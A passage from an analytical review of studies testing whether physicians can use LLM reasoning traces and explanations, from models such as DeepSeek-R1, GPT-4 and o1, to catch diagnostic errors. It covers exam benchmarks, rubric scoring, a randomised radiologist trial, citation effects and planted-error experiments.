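4. Drugs that dissolve clots are contraindicated when the clot has come from elsewhere in the body. This is false.
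5. The next step is therefore surgery to remove the clot. According to the answer key, the next step is a heparin drip.

The patient may well need the operation that R1 recommended, but he first needs heparin to keep the clot from growing while the hospital prepares to reopen the artery. Moëll and colleagues put this error in their highest risk category because he could lose the leg as a result of the delay.

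A careful reader could catch the false statement in step 4 by looking it up. Correcting it would not lead to the right answer, though, because it would only reopen the choice between surgery and clot-dissolving drugs, and heparin would still be missing. Only a reader who already knows that heparin comes first would notice the omission, and a physician who knows that can reject "surgery" without reading the trace. A junior doctor who doesn't know it would find three sound steps and an urgent, confident conclusion. The case shows that an expert could see R1's error, but it gives little evidence that the expert needed the trace to find it.

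Another of the seven errors is a much better reason to show the trace. R1 had to choose the developmental fault that was making a three-week-old baby vomit bile. It settled on the right option in its trace, the abnormal migration of part of the pancreas, but then gave the letter of a different option, a blocked duodenum. This kind of mismatch happened once in 100 questions. Anyone who read both the trace and the answer would notice it, even without medical training, and Moëll and colleagues recommend showing clinicians both for this reason.

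#### Disagreement about what went wrong

Even with the answer key, the paper describes some of R1's faults inconsistently. One question was about hexokinase, an enzyme that starts the breakdown of glucose. According to the clinician's account, R1 picked the right enzyme but wrongly concluded that it had a high maximum speed. According to a second analysis in the same paper, R1 wrongly assumed a low maximum speed. Another question was about a woman whose skin flushed after she took niacin for her cholesterol. In the clinician's account, R1 correctly attributed the flushing to the niacin and ruled out rare tumours. In the second analysis, R1 attributed it to the tumours. R1's answer was to replace the niacin with another drug, which fits the clinician's account.

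These may be mistakes in writing up the results, but they concern only seven traces, all of which the researchers knew to be wrong and had time to study. Only one clinician reviewed the traces, so there is no measure of how often another clinician would have found the same faults.

The researchers also judged the reasoning behind the 93 correct answers to be sound, though they discuss only four of these cases and report no scores. In one, R1 followed good medical practice in choosing an antibiotic for a pregnant woman with a bladder infection by ruling out drugs that were unsafe, too broad or likely to meet resistance. However, it is hard to tell whether the clinician would have objected to a bad argument for the right drug.

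A small follow-up test has the same problem. Moëll and colleagues gave the seven failed questions to GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, and told it to write out its reasoning before answering. It got six right. A physician then checked its explanations against three criteria, such as whether they followed guidelines, and passed exactly the six that accompanied correct answers. The inspection view predicts this perfect match between ratings and answers, but it would also occur if the physician knew the answers and marked the explanations accordingly.

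*DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the four models on 130 questions from a Chinese exam for senior ophthalmologists, in Chinese and in English. The questions were hard to guess because they had five to nine options and up to six correct answers. R1 got 86.2% right in Chinese and 80.8% in English, while o1 got 68.5% and 72.3%. Two ophthalmologists, both authors on the paper, independently sorted the four models' errors into categories they had drawn up in a pilot. On questions about diagnosis, the models most often ignored an important sign or part of the patient's history. On questions about treatment, they most often misinterpreted medical data or chose a treatment other than the standard first choice.

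The two ophthalmologists agreed very closely on why answers were wrong (kappa 0.885), but they already knew that the answers were wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have noticed the errors themselves. Reviewers could also assign some of the categories almost without reading the reasoning. In one case, the models had to choose tests to distinguish an infected tear gland from an inflammatory swelling that resembles a tumour. R1 chose a blood test and an ultrasound, which matched the answer key. o1 and Gemini chose an MRI scan. Xu and colleagues accept that this would also distinguish the two conditions, but at a higher cost. A reviewer could label that choice "overuse of non-first-line interventions" from the answer alone.

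### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

In the MedQA test, R1's reasoning traces averaged 8,118 characters when its answer was wrong and 3,648 when it was right. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032) despite the small number of errors. Moëll and colleagues propose a practical threshold of 5,000 characters, and consider an answer probably right if its trace is shorter than that.

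Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, found a similar pattern in 162 exam cases, where wrong answers typically came with longer reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro was both more accurate and more concise than R1. Without answer options, it got 88.9% right and used an average of 4.4 steps, while R1 got 80.9% right and used 13.1. These were steps in explanations that the researchers had prompted the models to write, so the result extends the pattern beyond raw traces.

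Longer reasoning traces are probably wrong more often because hard questions take more working and also produce more mistakes. Length would then be a sign of difficulty, and cutting a trace short would not make the answer better. If physicians give higher marks to fuller reasoning, they will tend to favour the traces that are most likely to be wrong. None of these studies tested whether physicians do this.

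R1's explanations also looked thorough, which was partly misleading. They cited an average of 18.7 references per case, of which 5.2 were unrelated to the case. Gemini cited more, but only 1.9 were unrelated. A reviewer of the paper asked whether R1's correct diagnoses rested on correct reasoning. In their *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews*, the researchers called this an excellent point but said it was outside the study's scope.

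### The R-IDEA rubric

Some researchers have tried to make ratings more consistent by using Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA), a ten-point scale that medical educators developed to assess the admission notes of doctors in training. Raters score four parts of a note, and a total of six or more counts as high-quality reasoning.

One of the exam cases that Bajwa and colleagues used shows what scores well on the scale. A 47-year-old smoker with high blood pressure has sudden chest pain, breathlessness and sweating, along with a heart murmur and weak pulses in both legs. The following note about him is invented.

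| Part of the note | Points | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | A 47-year-old smoker with hypertension has had severe chest pain, breathlessness and sweating for two hours, with a new diastolic murmur and weak femoral pulses. |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | 1. Heart attack. 2. Aortic dissection. 3. Pulmonary embolism. |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | He has two major risk factors for a heart attack, and pain with sweating is typical of one. |
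| Alternatives | 0–2 | Dissection is less likely because he does not describe tearing pain. Embolism is less likely because his legs are not swollen. |

The note is complete and orderly, but its diagnosis is wrong. The murmur and weak pulses point to aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and some treatments for a heart attack could make him bleed to death. A strict rater might take a point off the explanation for ignoring those two signs, but the note would still score well above six. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* states that rubrics of this kind do not directly measure how well a diagnosis fits the findings.

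#### Near-perfect scores for o1-preview

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is the most prominent study to use the rubric. It compares OpenAI's o1 series with physicians in six experiments. The R-IDEA experiment tested o1-preview, the early version of o1, on 20 virtual patients from a teaching programme. Each case had four stages, from arrival to test results, which gave 80 responses to score.

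| | Perfect R-IDEA scores |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 |
| Resident physicians | 16 of 72 |

The 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* reports that the researchers prompted o1-preview for a summary of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification, which closely match what the rubric rewards. The raters read this prompted explanation and never saw the model's hidden trace. Two internists on the research team did the scoring, and a third settled disagreements. They scored only o1-preview's responses because the other results came from an earlier study.

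Experienced physicians lost points in two thirds of the cases in the table, but this probably doesn't mean they reasoned badly in all of them. Physicians often write short notes, and a short note loses points on this scale even if the thinking behind it was excellent. A language model writes out every part of the note when asked. The scores are therefore good evidence that o1-preview documents its reasoning more fully than physicians do, but weaker evidence that it reasons better.

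For 18 of the same cases, physicians had listed the diagnoses that would be too dangerous to miss when the patient first arrived. o1-preview included a median of 92% of these diagnoses. Despite the large gap in R-IDEA scores, this result was not significantly better than that of the attending physicians, the residents or GPT-4, though with so few cases a real difference could have gone undetected.

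The raters gave identical scores to 79 of the 80 responses (kappa 0.89), but 78 of the final scores were perfect, which left very few responses on which two raters could reasonably differ. Agreement was lower (kappa 0.51) in the paper's emergency-room experiment, where two physicians graded lists of possible diagnoses for 76 real patients and the lists varied more in quality.

The paper reports blinding only for that experiment. The researchers reduced every response to a plain list of up to five diagnoses, and the graders usually said they couldn't tell whether a list came from a physician or a model. At the first assessment, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. This is strong evidence that o1 was good at diagnosis. But the researchers had to remove the explanations to disguise their source, so the best-controlled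 experiment in the paper doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound.

#### Good scores and incomplete information

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) applied an adapted R-IDEA to much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They wrote 20 difficult blood cancer cases and made the models request test results one at a time over three rounds. They collected 1,008 R-IDEA scores for the 17 models they classed as providing full traces.

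Claude Opus 4.6, not a physician, gave those scores. One author reviewed a random sample of 50, but the paper reports no agreement figure. Two other Claude models came first and third, so Opus 4.6 may have given higher scores to a familiar style. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Google's Gemini models because these provide only summaries of their reasoning. But Anthropic's and AWS's documentation indicates that recent Claude models return summaries too, so the highest-scoring "trace" in the study was probably a summary.

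The average R-IDEA score was 8.22 out of 10, and 91% of the texts reached the threshold for high quality. Accuracy was much lower, averaging 56.3% across all 32 models in the study. The paper's results section reports a positive correlation of 0.56 (p = 0.02) between R-IDEA scores and accuracy, so differences in the scores account for about 31% of the variation in accuracy. However, the abstract describes the scores as "decorrelated" from accuracy.

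Both descriptions can mislead a physician deciding whether to believe a particular trace. The correlation is across 17 models' averages, so it shows that models with higher-scoring reasoning tended to be more accurate overall. It doesn't show whether a trace that scores 9 is more likely to be right than a trace from the same model that scores 7. A physician usually has one trace from one model, and so needs the comparison within a model.

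Braitsch and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the gap between the scores and the accuracy. The models requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which offered the genetic results that determine treatment. Many then identified the right disease but not the subtype. Claude judged each trace by the information the model had at the time and found reasoning errors in only 8.8% of them. The researchers had told it not to count incomplete workups or missed findings, which they measured separately. A haematologist who checked such a trace line by line might also find little wrong with it. Checking which tests the model never requested would be more useful.

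## A randomised trial of step-by-step explanations with radiologists

High ratings for a model's reasoning do not show whether a physician would reject its wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues measured decisions directly in a randomised trial with 101 US radiologists, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026. Each radiologist assessed the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of picture quizzes for doctors, and each had a short history and one or two CT or MRI images. The original quiz is multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis, which made guessing harder.

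One group worked without a model. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, which has no reasoning training, with a different prompt used for each group.

| Group | Radiologists | Prompt in outline | Average length of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 24 | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 24 | Diagnose the patient | 63 words | 75% |
| Differential list | 30 | List and explain possible diagnoses | 209 words | 65% (first of five), 80% (any of five) |
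| Chain of thought | 23 | Diagnose and explain step by step | 189 words | 80% |

One case was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and others in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. Spitzer and colleagues print sample outputs that each group read for this case. With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 diagnosed metastatic melanoma of the eye and gave six reasons under separate headings. With the list prompt, it suggested five diagnoses, with metastatic carcinoma first and melanoma not among them.

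The "answer only" output for the same woman suggested a cancer that had spread from the eye, possibly a melanoma, and cited her scans and history as support. The radiologists given "answer only" outputs therefore saw some reasoning, so the trial partly compares a short justification with a long one.

### Diagnostic accuracy in the four groups

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
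|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought vs no help | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Chain of thought vs answer only | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Chain of thought vs differential list | +9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |
| Answer only vs no help | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Differential list vs no help | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |

The trial gives fairly strong evidence that chain-of-thought advice is better than no help. The evidence that it is better than a short answer is much weaker, since the interval for that difference almost reaches zero. The intervals cover only the variation among radiologists. Everyone in a group read the same 20 pieces of advice, and GPT-4 ran at a setting that lets its answers vary between runs, so a second run could have given a different group the best advice.

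Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors" in the model's predictions. LMU Munich's press release, *Medical diagnoses* (2026), adds that short answers and unexplained lists can lead to misplaced confidence. Higher accuracy can't establish either claim, because a radiologist who copied every chain-of-thought diagnosis without reading the reasons would have scored 80%. Spitzer and colleagues also note that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

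### How often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses

A better test is adherence, the share of cases in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's. When GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, the researchers counted a match with the first one.

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Answer only | Differential list | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
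| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

These figures allow a rough calculation of d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. Taking the cases in which both parts were right and those in which both were wrong:

- Chain of thought: z(90.8%) − z(30.4%) = 1.33 + 0.51 ≈ 1.8
- Answer only: z(90.1%) − z(30.6%) = 1.29 + 0.51 ≈ 1.8
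- Differential list: z(87.7%) − z(80.0%) = 1.16 − 0.84 ≈ 0.3

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were therefore no better at telling right advice from wrong than those who saw the short answer. The claim that step-by-step explanations help radiologists catch errors holds only in comparison with the list. LMU Munich's warning about short answers fits the data poorly, because radiologists who saw the short answer followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who saw the step-by-step explanation.

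The clearest sign of harm in the trial appeared in the list group. In three of the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong, the second was right, yet radiologists mostly stayed with wrong first diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages physicians from thinking of others. They cite older research on fault trees, diagrams of the possible causes of a failure, in which people overlooked causes that the diagram left out. This could explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that were not on the list, but not why they passed over the second entry. The list group also saw more wrong first diagnoses than the other groups, and some of those may have been mistakes that radiologists would readily make themselves.

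#### Where the 7.2 points came from

The group sizes make it possible to turn the percentages for the other two formats back into counts.

| | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Cases GPT-4 diagnosed correctly | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right diagnoses followed | 320 of 360 (88.9%) | 340 of 368 (92.4%) |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 34 of 120 (28.3%) | 28 of 92 (30.4%) |
| Right diagnoses followed, as a share of all answers | 66.7% | 73.9% |

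The last row differs by 7.2 points between the groups, which is all of chain of thought's lead over answer only. Radiologists' correct answers when GPT-4 was wrong added about the same amount to both groups' scores. Those answers came from four cases in the chain-of-thought group and five in the answer-only group, so radiologists who read the longer explanations may have been slightly better at finding the right diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong. But roughly half of the lead comes from GPT-4 being right about one more patient in the chain-of-thought group, and most of the rest from radiologists accepting its correct diagnoses more often.

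The trial could easily have missed a real effect on errors, because the chain-of-thought group had only four wrong cases. A rough 95% interval for the difference in how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses runs from about 10 percentage points lower with chain of thought to 14 points higher. This interval is too narrow because it treats each decision as independent, although each radiologist made several. The result is therefore consistent with either a useful benefit or a moderate harm.

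Whether the explanation was correct also made little difference. In the chain-of-thought group, half of the 16 correct diagnoses came with a wrong explanation, and radiologists followed those slightly more often than the ones with a correct explanation. This seems to count against the inspection view, although a radiologist can notice a bad reason and still accept a good diagnosis. In the eye case, GPT-4 listed "Pathological Confirmation" among its reasons because surgeons had removed the eye, but the case description gave no results from the tissue. A careful reader would object to that step and still diagnose melanoma.

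#### What the radiologists would have answered alone

The trial counts radiologists as adhering to GPT-4's advice whenever their diagnosis matches it, even if the advice didn't influence them. On eight cases where GPT-4 was almost certainly right in every format, radiologists without help gave the right diagnosis 77.6% of the time, which would count as adherence even though they never saw the advice. Much of the 90% adherence in the other groups is probably agreement of this kind.

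The same problem affects wrong diagnoses. Some radiologists who matched GPT-4's mistake would have made it anyway, while others rejected it because they recognised the disease on the scan. The high d′ of 1.8 therefore reflects the radiologists' own knowledge as well as their use of the advice. Every group could also test the diagnosis independently against the scan, in line with the outside-check view. This may be why the longer explanation added so little.

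Spitzer and colleagues asked for only one diagnosis per case, so nobody can tell which radiologists changed their minds. Chanda and colleagues could tell, because their physicians answered each question alone before answering with the model. Researchers could partly make up for this by counting how often the unaided radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' control group typed the same wrong diagnoses as GPT-4, and comparing that with the adherence in each group. The data for this are public.

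### Adjusting for the model's accuracy

Spitzer and colleagues ran their own check on the eight cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy on these cases was 77.6% without help, 89.6% with the answer only, 94.0% with chain of thought and 95.8% with the list. Chain of thought no longer had a significant effect.

The researchers object that this check excludes the cases in which advice mattered most. That is a fair point, and eight cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit. But the excluded cases include those in which one prompt produced a right diagnosis and another a wrong one, and the advantage of better advice has to be removed somehow before anyone can credit the explanation. The check also provides almost no evidence about whether radiologists catch errors, because scores were so high in every group that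 GPT-4 was probably right about all eight patients.

Their main reply is a logistic regression on all the cases, which adjusts for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high with chain of thought as with the answer only (95% interval 1.1 to 2.5) and 2.8 times as high as with the list. This is the best evidence in the paper that chain of thought helps for some reason other than GPT-4's higher accuracy.

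The regression adjusts for errors in the explanation, but these depend partly on the format, since a long explanation has more room for mistakes. The counts imply that 8 of the 16 right diagnoses in the chain-of-thought group came with a wrong explanation, compared with 2 of 15 in the answer-only group. If wrong explanations go with lower accuracy overall, the adjustment favours the chain-of-thought group by compensating for errors that its format produced. Adjusting only for whether the diagnosis was right would avoid this. The regression also estimates accuracy across all cases, while the claim about catching errors concerns only those in which GPT-4 was wrong.

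In other checks, chain of thought mostly keeps its advantage over no help, but its advantage over answer only is uncertain. When the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers, its lead fell to 4.6 points (1.0 to 8.1) over no help and to 2.5 over answer only. This adjustment may be too strict, because a step-by-step explanation is bound to be longer. When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills instead, the lead over no help was 15.1 points. The paper reports the corresponding lead over answer only as 7.0 points (−0.9 to 14.9), but it gives the same numbers for a comparison with the control group, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong.

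The article's dates for data collection contain another mistake. They run from 21 November to 1 December 2025, but *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*, a March 2025 preprint by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, had already reported the same three differences. This doesn't change the results, but it is a reason to check the paper's details against its data.

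Of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish and 11 failed an attention check. This could have inflated the chain-of-thought group's results if its long texts made careless readers more likely to leave. The list group is evidence against this, because its texts were even longer and it ended up as the largest group.

### Experience and subspecialty

If expertise helps radiologists find errors, the more experienced ones should gain more from seeing the model's reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues split their participants at 12 years of experience in radiology. In both halves, the chain-of-thought group tended to be more accurate than the no-help and list groups, so the benefit doesn't seem limited to either experience level. But each half had only about a dozen people per group, which is too few to detect a moderate difference.

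The 57 general radiologists did better with chain of thought than with the list (P = 0.011). They also did better with chain of thought than with the answer alone, but this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.0504), even though the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

For subspecialists, the researchers analysed only cases in each radiologist's own area, such as brain scans for neuroradiologists. Compared with no help, accuracy was about 13 points higher with chain of thought (P = 0.003), 8 points higher with the answer only (P = 0.057) and 4 points higher with the list (P = 0.35). Even radiologists who knew the area well did better with the model's advice, probably not only because it supplied facts they lacked.

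These results concern overall accuracy, so they don't show whether experience helps a reader resist a wrong argument. All the participants were qualified radiologists, so even the least experienced knew far more than a lay reader.

### From GPT-4's explanations to reasoning traces

The radiologists read explanations that the model was prompted to write, not reasoning traces. In the eye case, GPT-4 stated its diagnosis first and then gave six reasons. The doubts and abandoned diagnoses in a trace could help a radiologist see where the model went wrong, but they take time to read. The trial is therefore good evidence about explanations that physicians can read in a minute, but it provides little evidence of how they would use a trace of several thousand words.

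The chain-of-thought group also saw no wrong diagnoses with accurate explanations, which may be the most dangerous combination. Such an explanation might correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) included such cases in an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the advice was wrong but its explanation scored relatively well, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI if they saw the written explanation than if they saw only the advice.

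Participants also preferred written explanations to heatmaps that marked parts of the image, and they thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate, although the two were equally accurate. This supports the persuasion view. The explanations came from a small model trained on radiology reports, and the readers were less specialised than those in the radiology trial. Either difference could explain the less favourable result.

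In a smaller study with newer models, Jiyoung Song and colleagues had ten readers assess 100 chest imaging cases with advice from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, readers were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when the rationales were better written (odds ratio 1.71) and less likely when they had more expertise (0.54). In one case, a GPT model wrongly identified a tumour on the chest wall as a synovial sarcoma, and four of the five readers accepted the advice, which came with a rationale that scored four out of five for quality.

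In the closest comparable study of a reasoning model, *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six radiologists DeepSeek-R1's diagnoses and reasoning for 500 written brain MRI reports. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%. The advice changed the diagnosis in 128 cases, wrongly in 24 of them. Junior radiologists did not improve at detecting bleeding around the brain, which R1 sometimes mistook for another kind of bleed. The researchers suspect that these radiologists relied too much on R1.

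The study had no group that saw only R1's diagnoses, so it can't show what the reasoning contributed. The prompt also asked R1 to include its reasoning in the output, so the radiologists in this study too may have read a prompted explanation. They spent an average of 53 seconds on each report with R1's help and 61 seconds without it. Since they had more to read with R1 but finished sooner, they probably did not check the reasoning step by step.

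## Physicians who consult a model that is sometimes wrong

Physicians usually become more accurate when researchers give them DeepSeek-R1 as an assistant. The studies that report this gain seldom measure how often physicians followed R1 when it was wrong, or report whether they could see its reasoning trace. Randomised trials are also rare, making up only two of the 176 articles that Zhang and colleagues found on the use of DeepSeek's models in clinical decision support.

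### DeepSeek-R1 as an assistant

*A large language model improves clinicians' diagnostic performance* (Wu, Huang and He, 2025) describes a trial of 32 critical care residents, half of them randomly assigned to work with R1. Each resident diagnosed about three of 48 difficult cases from medical journals. Both groups could search PubMed and other references. The residents without R1 put the right diagnosis first in 27% of cases and took a median of 32 minutes per case. The residents with R1 did so in 58% of cases and took 16 minutes.

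R1 alone was right in 60% of cases, so a resident who always copied its first diagnosis would have done about as well as the assisted group. The paper doesn't report how the residents answered the 19 cases R1 got wrong.

The researchers prompted R1 to list possible diagnoses with a rationale for each, and the residents read these rationales. One case was a 37-year-old man with fever, jaundice and failing kidneys who had recently spent time by a river. R1 correctly diagnosed leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from contaminated water, and gave evidence for and against five alternatives. It listed jaundice with mostly indirect bilirubin as evidence for malaria, although this patient's bilirubin was mostly direct. A resident could have missed that mistake and still got the case right. The website that the researchers used normally shows R1's reasoning trace, but the researchers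 delivered the output to the residents and don't say whether they included the trace.

*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with the researchers' own system, Deep-DxSearch, which looks up guidelines and similar patients before it answers. Three physicians, with six, eight and more than ten years of experience, diagnosed 150 cases. They were right in 45.6% of cases unaided, 60.9% with R1 and 69.1% with Deep-DxSearch. The researchers built an interface that shows each step Deep-DxSearch takes, but they don't describe what the physicians saw from R1. The paper calls R1's chain of thought "opaque", so the physicians may have seen it and found it hard to check.

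The physicians rated the transparency of Deep-DxSearch's reasoning at 4.2 out of 5 and R1's at 3.3. However, the highest scores required evidence "anchored to verifiable sources", which favours a system built to retrieve them.

In a separate rating study, clinicians judged 942 steps that Deep-DxSearch had taken in 110 cases, and considered 99.3% of its internal reasoning steps valid or helpful. When physicians rated whole cases, they considered only 66.7% free of invented details. Both figures could be right if the invented details were in other kinds of steps, such as searches for similar patients. But physicians may also approve individual steps that they would question if they saw the whole argument.

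In a third study, the physicians definitely saw no reasoning trace. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis*, had three interns diagnose 200 patients in an emergency intensive care unit, first alone and then after reading DeepSeek's output. The researchers say they used R1 with its "deep-think" feature switched off. But according to *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, users select R1 on DeepSeek's website by switching that feature on, so the interns may have used an ordinary DeepSeek model rather than R1.

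| Study | Readers | Unaided | With the model | Model alone | Trace visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 32 residents | 27% | 58% | 60% | Not stated |
| Zheng and colleagues (R1 only) | 3 physicians | 45.6% | 60.9% | – | Not stated |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 interns | 68% | 79% | 86% | No |

The interns became more accurate with DeepSeek's help but did worse than the model itself. DeepSeek diagnosed 172 patients correctly and the assisted interns diagnosed 158, so the interns must have misdiagnosed at least 14 patients whom DeepSeek had diagnosed correctly. Physicians who distrust a good model can also harm patients, and a study that counts only wrong advice would miss this.

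### Physicians who saw the model's reasoning

A newer study, *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), did show physicians step-by-step reasoning. The researchers ran OpenAI's o3 on 315 cases twice, once with tools such as literature search and once without. Three physicians from different health systems compared the two versions of the reasoning and preferred the one with tools in 84.1% of cases. They weren't told which was which, but the search steps would have made it easy to guess.

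One case involved a 24-year-old woman with palpitations, a pulse of 194 and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the usual first drug for her heart rhythm. With tools, it also started with adenosine, but then searched the guidelines to check whether the drug was safe for someone with asthma. The search showed that adenosine could dangerously narrow her airways, and o3 switched to verapamil, the correct answer. A physician who read this reasoning could follow why the recommendation changed and look up the guideline.

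The paper describes the texts as complete reasoning traces from the ChatGPT website. But OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning, so the physicians probably read summaries of it along with the search steps. The comparison is also better evidence about tools than about traces, because the physicians saw reasoning in both versions.

The physicians then ranked three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The third answer came from GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training. The physicians ranked o3 with tools first in 48.9% of cases, o3 without tools in 32.1% and GPT-4o in 19.0%. Yan and colleagues counted a case as over-reliance if the top-ranked answer was wrong, and report that physicians over-relied on o3 with tools. But the physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, so if all three were wrong, the case would count as over-reliance even if the physician would have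 used none of them on a patient.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a study in a primary care clinic where researchers withheld the model's traces from physicians, mainly because the traces were too long to read before seeing the patient. The researchers also found that the model's confidence rose during a conversation but had no relation to whether its diagnosis was right. They conclude that physicians are unlikely to diagnose better just because they can see a trace.

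The finding about confidence only weakly supports that conclusion, because a physician could ignore how confident the model sounds and still notice that it has overlooked a symptom. The practical objection is stronger, because a busy physician may have no time to read a trace. Neither study compared physicians who saw a trace with physicians who saw only the answer, so the question remains open.

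### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The physicians in the o3 study preferred reasoning that came with retrieved evidence. Chanda and colleagues measured how such evidence affects decisions. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, answers questions using the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, and cites what it finds. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then again after seeing CORA's answer and judging whether each cited source supported it. They did not see a reasoning trace.

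Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, its answer matched the physician's original one, so some of the harmful changes were probably slips or second thoughts.

The physicians' reliance depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

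| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected by right advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians nearly always kept their own right one. When a citation did seem to support it, they gave up their right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The same figures give a rough sensitivity (d′):

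- Supportive citation: z(76.9%) − z(65.2%) = 0.74 − 0.39 ≈ 0.3
- No supportive citation: z(34.0%) − z(8.0%) = −0.41 + 1.41 ≈ 1.0

Physicians accepted more of the advice overall when it came with citations that seemed to support it, and they were worse at judging it. The second finding is less certain because it rests on only 48 decisions about wrong advice.

The physicians had good reason to take citations seriously, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters saw a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. But the citation was not an independent check, because the system that gave the wrong answer had also chosen the source. A physician who reads a well-chosen passage may feel that they have looked the matter up when they have seen only evidence for one answer. The outside-check view therefore holds only if the physician or someone else, rather than the system,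 chooses the test.

The researchers didn't randomly assign supportive citations. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, even though the researchers asked physicians to rate support separately from correctness. An experiment could settle this by showing physicians the same wrong answer with and without a plausible source.

### Errors planted in R1's advice

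Some researchers plant errors in a model's advice because natural errors give them few decisions to study. Yang, Zhang and Wang did this in *Bridging the experience gap* (2026), using R1 and 48 anaesthesiologists at a hospital in Guangdong, China. They randomly assigned 32 juniors, who had about three years of experience, to work alone or with R1. The other 16 were seniors with at least 15 years of experience, who worked alone as a benchmark.

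Everyone wrote plans for the same 20 scenarios. In the assisted group, each junior wrote a plan alone, read R1's advice, and then revised the plan. Two senior experts scored the final plans out of 100 without knowing who had written them.

| | Juniors alone | Juniors with R1 | Seniors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.67 | 86.00 | 91.67 |
| Comprehensiveness | 53.67 | 84.33 | 90.67 |
| Safety | 70.67 | 90.33 | 94.33 |

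R1 clearly helped the juniors. The remaining gap between them and the seniors was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the groups were equal, because the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 4 points in the juniors' favour to 15 points in the seniors' favour.

#### How many errors the juniors caught

The researchers put errors in the advice for five of the 20 scenarios. Each of the 16 assisted juniors therefore saw five errors, for a total of 80.

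| Planted error | Example | Caught by assisted juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose (2 scenarios) | Milligrams in place of micrograms | 11 of 32 (34.4%) |
| Missed contraindication (2 scenarios) | Ignoring a severely narrowed heart valve | 9 of 32 (28.1%) |
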